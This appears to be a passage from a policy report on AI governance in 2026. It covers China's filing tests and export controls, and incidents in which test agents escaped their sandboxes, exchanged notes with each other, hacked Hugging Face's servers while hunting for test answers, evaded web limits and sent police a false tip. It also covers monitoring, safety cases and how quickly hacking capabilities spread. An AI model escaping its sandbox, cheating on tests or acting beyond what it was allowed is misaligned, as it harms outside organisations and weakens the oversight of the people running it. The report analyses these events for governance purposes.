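A technical standard of February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, turned these general duties into tests, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 version lists 31 risks in five groups: breaches of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The developer, or an outside body it hires, must meet pass marks that include these:

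| What the assessors check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Under the last test, a model may wrongly refuse no more than 15 of the 300 questions. These cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, so to pass, a developer has to train the model to give answers that officials will accept, rather than to refuse everything political.

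The developer sends its assessment, list of blocked keywords and test questions to the provincial office of the CAC. Officials there try the service themselves before passing the file to Beijing. The procedure is formally a filing, but it works like a licence because a service offered to the public cannot operate without it. An app that only calls a model whose filing has been accepted can use a simpler registration.

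The CAC counted 302 services, rather than frontier models, that had completed the filing by the end of 2024, and more than 600 by November 2025. The Chinese rules have no compute threshold, so a small company with a travel chatbot may have to file, whereas the EU's systemic-risk duties and the American state laws cover only a few of the largest developers.

The tests do not separate censorship from safety. The same keyword filter can block instructions for a bomb and a question about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. The tests give users some protection, particularly against discrimination and breaches of privacy, but they mostly measure how the finished product answers. The EU's Code focuses more on the most harmful things a model can do. A Chinese model with strong hacking abilities could pass if it refused the questions it was supposed to refuse. Under the 2024 standard, providers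 should watch for models that deceive people or copy themselves, and for misuse in making malware or biological weapons, but the standard sets no pass mark for these risks.

A process-oriented approach is therefore not necessarily liberal or democratic. Much depends on who defines harm and whether anyone can challenge the definition. In the EU, elected legislators wrote the duties, civil-society groups advise on them and a court can overturn the regulator's decisions. In China, a regulator tied to the ruling party decides which political answers are harmful, and a company that disagrees is unlikely to win in court. Chinese officials did loosen the 2023 Measures after public comment on a much stricter draft, but they kept the political test.

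### Framework 2.0 and loss of control

Chinese officials have also written about dangers that the filing tests largely miss. In September 2025 the national cybersecurity standards committee and the state's computer emergency response centre published version 2.0 of the *AI Safety Governance Framework*. It covers ordinary problems such as bias and data leaks, but also AI assistance with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the possibility that future AI will escape human control. Preventing loss of control is one of its governing principles. The first version, published a year earlier, had already raised the prospect of systems that acquire resources, copy themselves and try to take power from people.

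Framework 2.0 recommends that people keep final authority over AI systems and have the means to intervene in an emergency. It would also grade risks by how people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. But it is guidance, and doesn't oblige developers to test for loss of control or to hold back a model that fails. MIRI had asked the American senators to take account of the same danger.

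### The order to undo the Manus deal

China's first major access-oriented decision of 2026 concerned the ownership of Butterfly Effect, the maker of Manus, an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports for its users. Butterfly Effect had offices in Beijing and Wuhan before it laid off staff in China and rebranded Manus as a Singaporean company in summer 2025. On 29 December, Manus announced that it was joining Meta in a deal worth about $2 billion. Chambers and Partners' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* points out that, on its face, the transaction took place outside China, between an American buyer and a company in Singapore.

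On 27 April 2026, the investment-security office of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top planning agency, prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. The lawyer Zhou (2026) writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that this is probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under investment rules that took effect in 2021.

The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, so every account of its motive is an inference. The law firm O'Melveny notes that the order referred to the Manus "project", not to a particular legal entity, and takes this as a sign that officials were looking past the Singaporean registration to the Chinese business behind it.

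Officials also summoned Manus's two founders to Beijing in March and then barred them from leaving the country, according to a Reuters report cited by Quartz (2026). By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). In August, Manus announced that it would become independent again, which China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) called a rare unwinding of a high-profile cross-border deal. Manus told some users that it would delete everything they had created since Meta acquired the company, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

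Foreigners can still use Manus. The order kept an American company from owning Manus's technology and employing its team, whereas the limit Commerce Secretary Lutnick imposed in June applied to Anthropic's customers. Each government acted against a single company without publishing its reasons.

### What the Commerce Ministry discussed

Reuters reported on 7 July that China's Ministry of Commerce had spent the past month discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai attended the talks, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The proposals covered closed and open models, including some not yet released.

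Officials also considered treating the leak or theft of AI technology as a national-security offence and limiting who could fund Chinese AI start-ups. *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026) reported that the measures might apply only to future models and might never take effect. According to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), the Financial Times reported two weeks later that the proposals also covered training data and chip designs, partly to stop strategic technology from falling under Western ownership.

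The month of talks overlapped with the shutdown of Anthropic's models in the United States. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests that Beijing had seen the US government work with developers to control dangerous tools like Mythos and wanted similar power. But leaders of Chinese AI laboratories reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of the July AI conference in Shanghai. The two reports are compatible if officials were thinking mainly about models that did not yet exist.

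### The October draft

On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a formal proposal to add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's export-control catalogue. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation of the existing version, explains that the catalogue has two parts, a list of technologies that nobody may export and a longer list of technologies subject to restrictions.

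The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict AI for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). It would also ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive state data, and of agents that serve national defence or core government work, as Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports.

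For most foreign customers, the form of access matters more than the list. Suppose a bank in Brazil wants to use a Chinese model that contains restricted technology. The rules described in Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) would work roughly like this:

- If the bank uses the model through an API, a website or an app, the controls on language models do not apply.
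- If the developer runs the model in Brazil on its own cloud, it may qualify for a simpler licensing procedure.
- If the developer installs the model on the bank's servers, it may need an export licence.
- If the developer publishes the weights for everyone, it may qualify for an automatic licence. Weights that are already public are outside the controls.

The draft is much closer to the Biden administration's repealed category 4E091 than to Lutnick's June order. Like 4E091, it does not restrict hosted use, and it could make it easier for a developer to publish its weights openly than to share them with a single bank.

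One part is already binding and has required exporters, since 16 October, to register transfers and foreign licences of the listed technologies, including deals already under way. On 22 October a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. The account said AI companies could carry on selling their products "as usual", as quoted in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that foreigners were already using DeepSeek's models, so the news did not open a new market.

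| Chinese measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Undoing Meta's purchase of Manus | Ordered in April 2026; Manus announced its independence in August |
| Registering exports of the listed technologies | In force since 16 October |
| Banning or restricting exports of 23 AI technologies | Formal draft; public comment closed on 15 November |
| Limiting foreigners' use of the most advanced models | Discussed by July; the October draft exempts hosted use |
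| National-security penalties for leaks and theft | Discussed |
| Limits on who may fund AI start-ups | Discussed |

### Why China keeps publishing weights

Strict limits on foreign access would conflict with how Chinese AI has spread. Most Chinese laboratories publish their weights and charge far less than foreign competitors for their best products. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, describes a cycle in which wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. By March, developers had made over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. Even Baidu, which had kept its models closed, now publishes some of its flagship weights, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

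Open release also helps China cope with US chip controls. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* argues that if a country cannot accumulate as much hardware as its rival, it can let developers around the world improve its software. China's president, Xi Jinping, said in July that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing".

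Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* that China gives up control of each open-weight model it publishes, even over its use in cyberattacks. The domestic filing does little to prevent such misuse, because the download doesn't include the company's keyword filters and users can train away many of the refusals that the assessors counted.

The October draft lets China postpone the choice between influence and control. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available to download within a week of the draft's publication, so the registration duty has not stopped open releases. But officials now have a record of certain transfers before they happen. If a Chinese laboratory built a model with Mythos's hacking skill, officials could refuse it the automatic licence and keep its weights in China. They can no longer do this with the Qwen weights already released.

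### Danger and advantage on the same list

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry means the draft controls partly to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and alter malicious software on their own. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson who called the revision routine and said it "does not target any specific country, region or entity". The fear of misuse is plausible, since in September China and the United States set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other, which would make little sense if both cared only about winning.

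The rest of the catalogue suggests that China also wants to protect its lead in some technologies. The draft would ban exports of techniques for modifying dangerous microbes, which is easy to defend on safety grounds. But it would also control ways of making solar cells, and a 2025 revision added battery manufacturing. China leads in both of these technologies, which pose no safety threat.

The clauses on language models are consistent with both protecting industry and preventing misuse. Because they exempt hosted use, a foreign hacker can still send prompts to a Chinese model, but a foreign competitor cannot study its weights without a transfer that officials may be able to block. That looks like an effort to protect industry. However, a developer has more control over hosted users than over customers with their own copy, so a government worried only about misuse might make the same exemption.

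If relations with the United States improved, Beijing could bargain away limits that protect a commercial lead, much as President Trump let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China in return for a share of the proceeds. It would have less reason to give up a ban on exporting tools that write malware, because criminals could use those tools against China too.

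## Incidents inside AI companies before release

Export controls and trusted-partner lists determine which outsiders may use a model. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers during one of OpenAI's own tests. Anthropic later reported incidents from its own tests and staff use. The people affected were not customers, and no foreign adversary took part.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

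OpenAI was measuring how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, could hack. It ran them without many of the safeguards its customers' versions have, in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have had no open internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), a research prototype that the company never intended to release did most of the damage.

The models worked as agents, with many copies each carrying out a task on its own. Some found flaws in the test environment, reached the internet and exchanged notes with other copies. They then looked for the test's answers on Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and took credentials for its messaging system. They also gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster. OpenAI says its customers' data and products were unaffected.

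The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload an internal service |
| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
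| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert leads staff to the agents' activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

The leaders handling the July outage did not know how significant the agents' messages were. They had the damaged service rebuilt, and the tests resumed a few days before the break-in.

### Other companies, smaller incidents

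OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, and on 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had entered real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside tester's environment had internet access by mistake, although the models had been told they had none. A few days later Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, so confusion about what was real does not fully explain this behaviour.

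Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers milder behaviour. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and judged the real-world impact minimal. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request, so outsiders cannot easily check that judgment.

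The public knows about one case. *Anthropic coupe l'accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* (Loupia, 2026) reports that during a test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and that the mistake came to light two months later.

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that OpenAI had just described another unreleased model that escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Meta has also disclosed incidents in which its models reached real organisations during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

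### Which duties applied?

California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. Under that law, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, has no such condition. Its 72-hour limit would have given OpenAI until about 22 July to report it.

SB 53's confidential summaries of risk from internal use are more relevant, but they are normally due only every three months. If OpenAI had filed one on 30 June, the next might not have arrived until the end of September. It is also unclear whether training or testing a model counts as using it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote for California and EU law, covers internal use only in some cases. SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so this partial coverage also limits what the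 state can enforce.

The EU's duties are broader, but their application is uncertain. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* shows that the Act's definition of a serious incident fits frontier models poorly, because a purely digital intrusion may cause none of the listed harms. The Commission's guidelines therefore also count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure as serious incidents, and the Code of Practice has similar wording. The agents' control of OpenAI's research cluster seems to qualify as such a breach.

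OpenAI could argue that the Act does not cover an unreleased research model. That argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale on 9 July. Sol agents reproduced one of the attacks and copied private test data into a public dataset. If the Code's five-day limit ran from the alert on 19 July, OpenAI had until 24 July to report. Benifei complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a blog post, but the post appeared on 21 July, before that deadline, so the complaint does not prove that OpenAI reported late. If the limit ran from the sightings in May, OpenAI was weeks late.

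The voluntary US review would not have covered the research model, because the review starts from a planned release to trusted partners and OpenAI did not plan to release the model. When officials previewed GPT-5.6 in June, agents running the research model had already been reaching the internet from inside the company. Government testing can also give a model an opportunity to act outside its limits, as the incident at Britain's AI Security Institute shows.

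Most of Anthropic's October cases were probably too minor to trigger any of these duties, so Anthropic reported them largely by choice. The false tip caused no injury or serious damage, and Haiku 4.5 was a small model that had been on sale since 2025. The EU's rules might cover the case in which Claude ran commands on a server, but the server was not Anthropic's, and it is unclear whether such a breach is "related to the model".

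### Restricting outsiders or insiders

If the government had barred every customer from OpenAI's models in July, the research model would still have been running. The ban would also have applied to a safer version of Sol than the one under test. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same hacking test, and found that using ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold.

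Some of the danger develops during training. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication between agents became more common over the course of a training run that contributed to the research model. To test whether cheating can lead to other dangerous behaviour, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments that models had cheated in or could cheat in. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Anthropic's production models did not behave nearly as badly in the same simulations. The company says cheating is one of several causes, but the experiment suggests that a model can acquire these tendencies long before anyone decides who may buy it.

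Access-oriented measures still help. Chip controls reduce the number of companies that can train such models, though OpenAI and Anthropic can buy chips freely. Limits on access inside the company are more useful, because a model that escapes its sandbox can do less if it cannot reach its own weights or send them anywhere. After the break-in, OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. Anthropic has reduced the number of staff and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and its computing clusters now block outbound traffic by default.

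Anthropic is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. These controls depend on an employee's job and task, whereas the June export order was based on nationality, which does not affect how likely a researcher is to misconfigure a test.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI delayed its frontier reinforcement learning runs and in August paused such training on the latest models it intended to release. It now requires monitoring of the models' written reasoning in all training and tests that use tools and involve models at least as capable as Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI already had such monitors but had not run them on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before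 the models broke into Hugging Face. According to eWeek, the monitoring adds 20% to the computing used during development.

These changes did not immediately solve the problem. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November) describes another pause from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

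Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations in October. Anthropic also asks outside testers to have the model try to escape the sandbox under close supervision before a test begins, and to confirm that every task has a solution. OpenAI's experience supports the second request. During the break-in, 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a group of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved.

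OpenAI also wants developers to work towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. Unlike a safety framework, which describes a developer's general rules, a safety case has to justify a particular run. In a safety case for a training run, the developer might claim that the model cannot reach the internet, present the results of attempts to escape, and explain what would contain the model if an attempt succeeded. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. But it treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

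### Rules for what happens behind closed doors

All of these measures are voluntary, and a company under commercial pressure could drop them. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026), Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. The July break-in is strong evidence for this view. A law that applies only at release does not require a developer to protect companies such as Hugging Face from a model it intends to keep for itself. Outsiders also cannot take precautions against a model they do not know exists.

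Martin and Kelly go further, arguing in Just Security's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that the development process can be constrained, verified, reported on and independently audited. In OpenAI's case, a rule might have barred hacking tests unless reasoning monitors were running. An inspector could have verified compliance from the company's records, without predicting what the model would do or judging how much risk was acceptable. The company would have had to report any run that broke the rule, and an auditor could have compared its reports with its logs.

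A limit like this would be easier to enforce than SB 53's duty to follow a framework that the developer wrote, because it would be the same for every company. But it would still cover only dangers that someone had thought of. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. A useful rule would therefore require several independent layers of protection.

Some people who see the models in strategic terms also support outside oversight. *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) says governments now view frontier AI as a national asset, and uses the sandbox escapes to argue for independent oversight. If a model is valuable enough to keep from rivals, the government has good reason to check that its owner can control it.

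### Too slow, or too trusting?

One objection is that process rules cannot keep up. The agents took about two days to get from their first Hugging Face credentials to several of its server clusters, so even a 72-hour report would have come too late to stop them. Models also change faster than rules. By 1 September, six weeks after disclosing the break-in, OpenAI had concluded that another model, Astra, was the first to meet its "critical" threshold for hacking, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

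ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) accepts that AI development may move faster than any fixed schedule for reviewing standards. It proposes confidential quarterly disclosures on how far AI has automated AI research, with material changes reported within four business days. These reports would help officials update the rules, but they would not stop an attack in progress. The law would also have to require protection before a run begins. Monitors that were already on could have alerted staff in time, however slowly the regulator worked.

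Dependence on self-reporting is harder to fix. A company cannot report what it has failed to notice or understand, and OpenAI did not understand the signs it saw in May. In September it confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission in the middle of the year. According to Görgen's *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026), OpenAI had not noticed the access at the time.

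Görgen mainly criticizes the "morally binding" commitment that President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed on 29 September. The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives reports or can impose penalties. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI considers voluntary company reports insufficient and wants incident reporting to be mandatory. OpenAI itself now supports binding rules. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, cites the break-in and asks governments to require developers to secure the systems they control.

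Outside assessors reduce the need to trust the company. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the models' behaviour in the July incident and published their own report. In November OpenAI began letting METR and three other groups assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the rules on conflicts of interest and publication. But a company can stop inviting assessors. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's similar practice of permitting independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight. A legal right of entry, like the one the FRONTIER Act would give its verifiers, would be a better guarantee of access.

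Victims can also give regulators information that the developer does not control. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alert. A regulator that took reports from victims as well as developers could have started looking for the source before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible.

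## How long restrictions on access can work

Access limits depend on scarcity, but the American measures of 2025 and 2026 rely on very different delays:

| Measure | How long it holds back wider access |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 | 13 days |
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days for the government, then an unspecified period for trusted partners |
| Anthropic's Project Glasswing | About nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 |
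| The AI Diffusion Rule | About 12 months |
| Chip controls on China | No stated period |

The June order against Anthropic's models set no time limit either, and according to Anthropic's evidence, other models already offered the same help. The EU's Code of Practice evidently allows for the spread of capabilities, since its security rules exempt any model less capable than one the public can already download.

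A restricted capability can spread in four ways. Another developer can publish the weights of an equally capable model. A developer with less money can wait until training costs fall enough for it to build one. A rival can train its own model on the restricted model's outputs, and a thief can steal the restricted model's weights.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Open weights are the easiest route to measure because the release dates are public. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score to when the open model's weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. The lag grows daily until someone publishes a better open model, so by 3 December it was 93 days. The best American open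 model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, made a similar comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months. It treated an open model as having caught up unless the closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. When it required the open model to score higher, the lag rose to six months. Its average for January 2023 to October 2025 had been three months, so open models had not been closing the gap on this measure.

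The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 on public ones. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

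When access restrictions are meant to stop hackers, a model's hacking ability matters more than its average score. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models in this area, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains the range. On short tasks that test single skills, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself, it was nearly seven months behind. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put its successor, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind.

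A model with a high average score can still be weak at hacking. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that in May Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and that ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled Fable and GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. The release did not disprove Amodei's estimate, because UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model far behind at hacking. In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The strongest models managed to run arbitrary code in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

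Kimi K3 could still be dangerous to a weakly defended company. It completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, and a real attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, 22 attempts give about a 90% chance of at least one success. AISI estimated that a run of this exercise cost $46 with GLM-5.2, and at that price 22 attempts would cost about $1,000. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and a real security team might notice the attacker long before the 22nd attempt.

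A stronger model soon followed. In August the Chinese developer Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study for Anthropic, concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived about five months after Mythos Preview launched. In the study's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the government testers similarly found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

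All of these lags are backward-looking. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes them from the forward-looking gap, the time a laggard will need to reach today's best performance. An official deciding whether to restrict a new model needs to know the forward-looking gap, but nobody can measure it in advance. AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict how soon open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that an open model had matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 came out in June and Kimi's weights in November, so the lag was about five months.

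### Waiting for cheaper training

A developer that cannot download or copy a model can wait until training becomes cheaper. Suppose the cost of matching a given model halves every h months. A developer with budget B can then match a model that originally cost C after this many months:

wait = h × log2(C / B)

Suppose the model costs $1 billion and the developer's budget is $10 million. The cost must fall a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 halvings. The developer waits about 53 months if the cost halves every 8 months, or about 27 months if it halves every 4.

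The real rate is uncertain. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a 2024 estimate that better algorithms double the value of a given amount of compute about every 8 months, and assumes that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year. Together these rates halve the cost about every 6 months, which implies a wait of about 40 months. Ball estimates that the cost falls tenfold in roughly a year, which implies a wait of 24 months.

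The formula covers only the cost of matching the model, and assumes the developer already has the staff, chips and know-how. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments rather than the final training run, so a newcomer with $10 million might need to wait longer. Someone who only wants to run a model needs much less. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year, but another developer must first train and publish them.

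Cheaper training also helps the leader. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) distinguishes this "performance effect" from an "access effect". If training becomes ten times cheaper, a developer with $10 million can build what used to cost $100 million (the access effect), while a company with $1 billion can build what used to cost $10 billion. The company keeps its lead, but it can no longer keep the older capability scarce.

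### Distillation and theft

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, shortens the wait. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively estimates that distillation lets a developer reach similar broad capabilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. In the illustration, using five times less compute would cut the 53 months to 35 and the 27 months to 17.

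Distilling a model does not require very many of its answers. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. MiniMax, one of three Chinese developers that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude, may have collected 100 billion tokens. But smaller distilled models retain less of the original's ability. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

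Distillation could help explain why open models are so close behind. According to Epoch AI, Chinese and open-model developers have about a tenth of their leading rivals' compute. If their training compute differs by the same factor, the formula gives a wait of 13 to 27 months, much longer than the lags that Epoch AI and AISI measured. If distillation reduced the training compute they need fivefold, the wait would fall to between 4 and 8 months. This is close to the measured lags, but the match may be a coincidence, since these developers also copy published research and hire people from other laboratories.

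Access limits can slow distillation because rivals need the model's answers to train their own. A developer can withhold those answers from most rivals by offering its best model only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that reliance on distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results on the hardest hacking tasks. One possible reason is that the public versions of American models block such requests, which leaves fewer useful answers to copy. Epoch AI adds that developers usually need large-scale reinforcement learning of their own, not just copied answers, to build strong reasoning models.

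Theft of a model's weights could end the wait for access immediately. Nobody publishes a comparable measurement of theft, and a careful thief would leave little evidence. A 400-gigabyte file of weights takes less than an hour to send at one gigabit per second. If the owner limits outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, the transfer takes about 37 days, which gives security staff much more time to notice it.

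The harm also depends on who steals the weights. A foreign intelligence service might keep them secret, so that criminals never get them, whereas an employee who posts them online gives them to everyone. But the intelligence service is better at stealing weights, and its government may have enough chips to run the model for millions of users. The EU Code does not always require developers to guard against theft by such a service.

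The shortest of the four routes sets the real window:

| Route | Time before others have the capability | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper training | 27 to 53 months in the illustration | A developer with $10 million |
| Cheaper training with distillation | 17 to 35 months in the illustration | The same developer, if it can collect the answers |
| Open weights | About 4 to 7 months for hacking in 2026 | Anyone with enough hardware to run the model |
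| Theft | None after a successful theft | The thief, and anyone the thief shares it with |

Defenders can expect about half a year before open-weight models catch up, unless someone steals the weights first. They could not have relied on the AI Diffusion Rule's full 12-month delay for hacking in 2026, because open-weight models would have caught up sooner. Smuggled chips would have shortened the delay further.

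### Finishing the repairs in time

A head start helps only if users install the fixes before it ends, and a published fix can help attackers at first. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked backwards from each fix to the flaw and built attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. A user only had to load a malicious page for the attacker to read files and steal saved passwords. Every flaw that Glasswing's partners find could create the same opportunity if the fix appears in public code before it reaches users. Reducing the time between publishing a fix and delivering it would improve security whichever model the attackers use.

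Open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Delangue's point seems right for defenders like Hugging Face, whose engineers can put a new model to work during an attack, and Papadatos's seems right for small hospitals, which may take months to install an ordinary update.

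### Delay or permanent control

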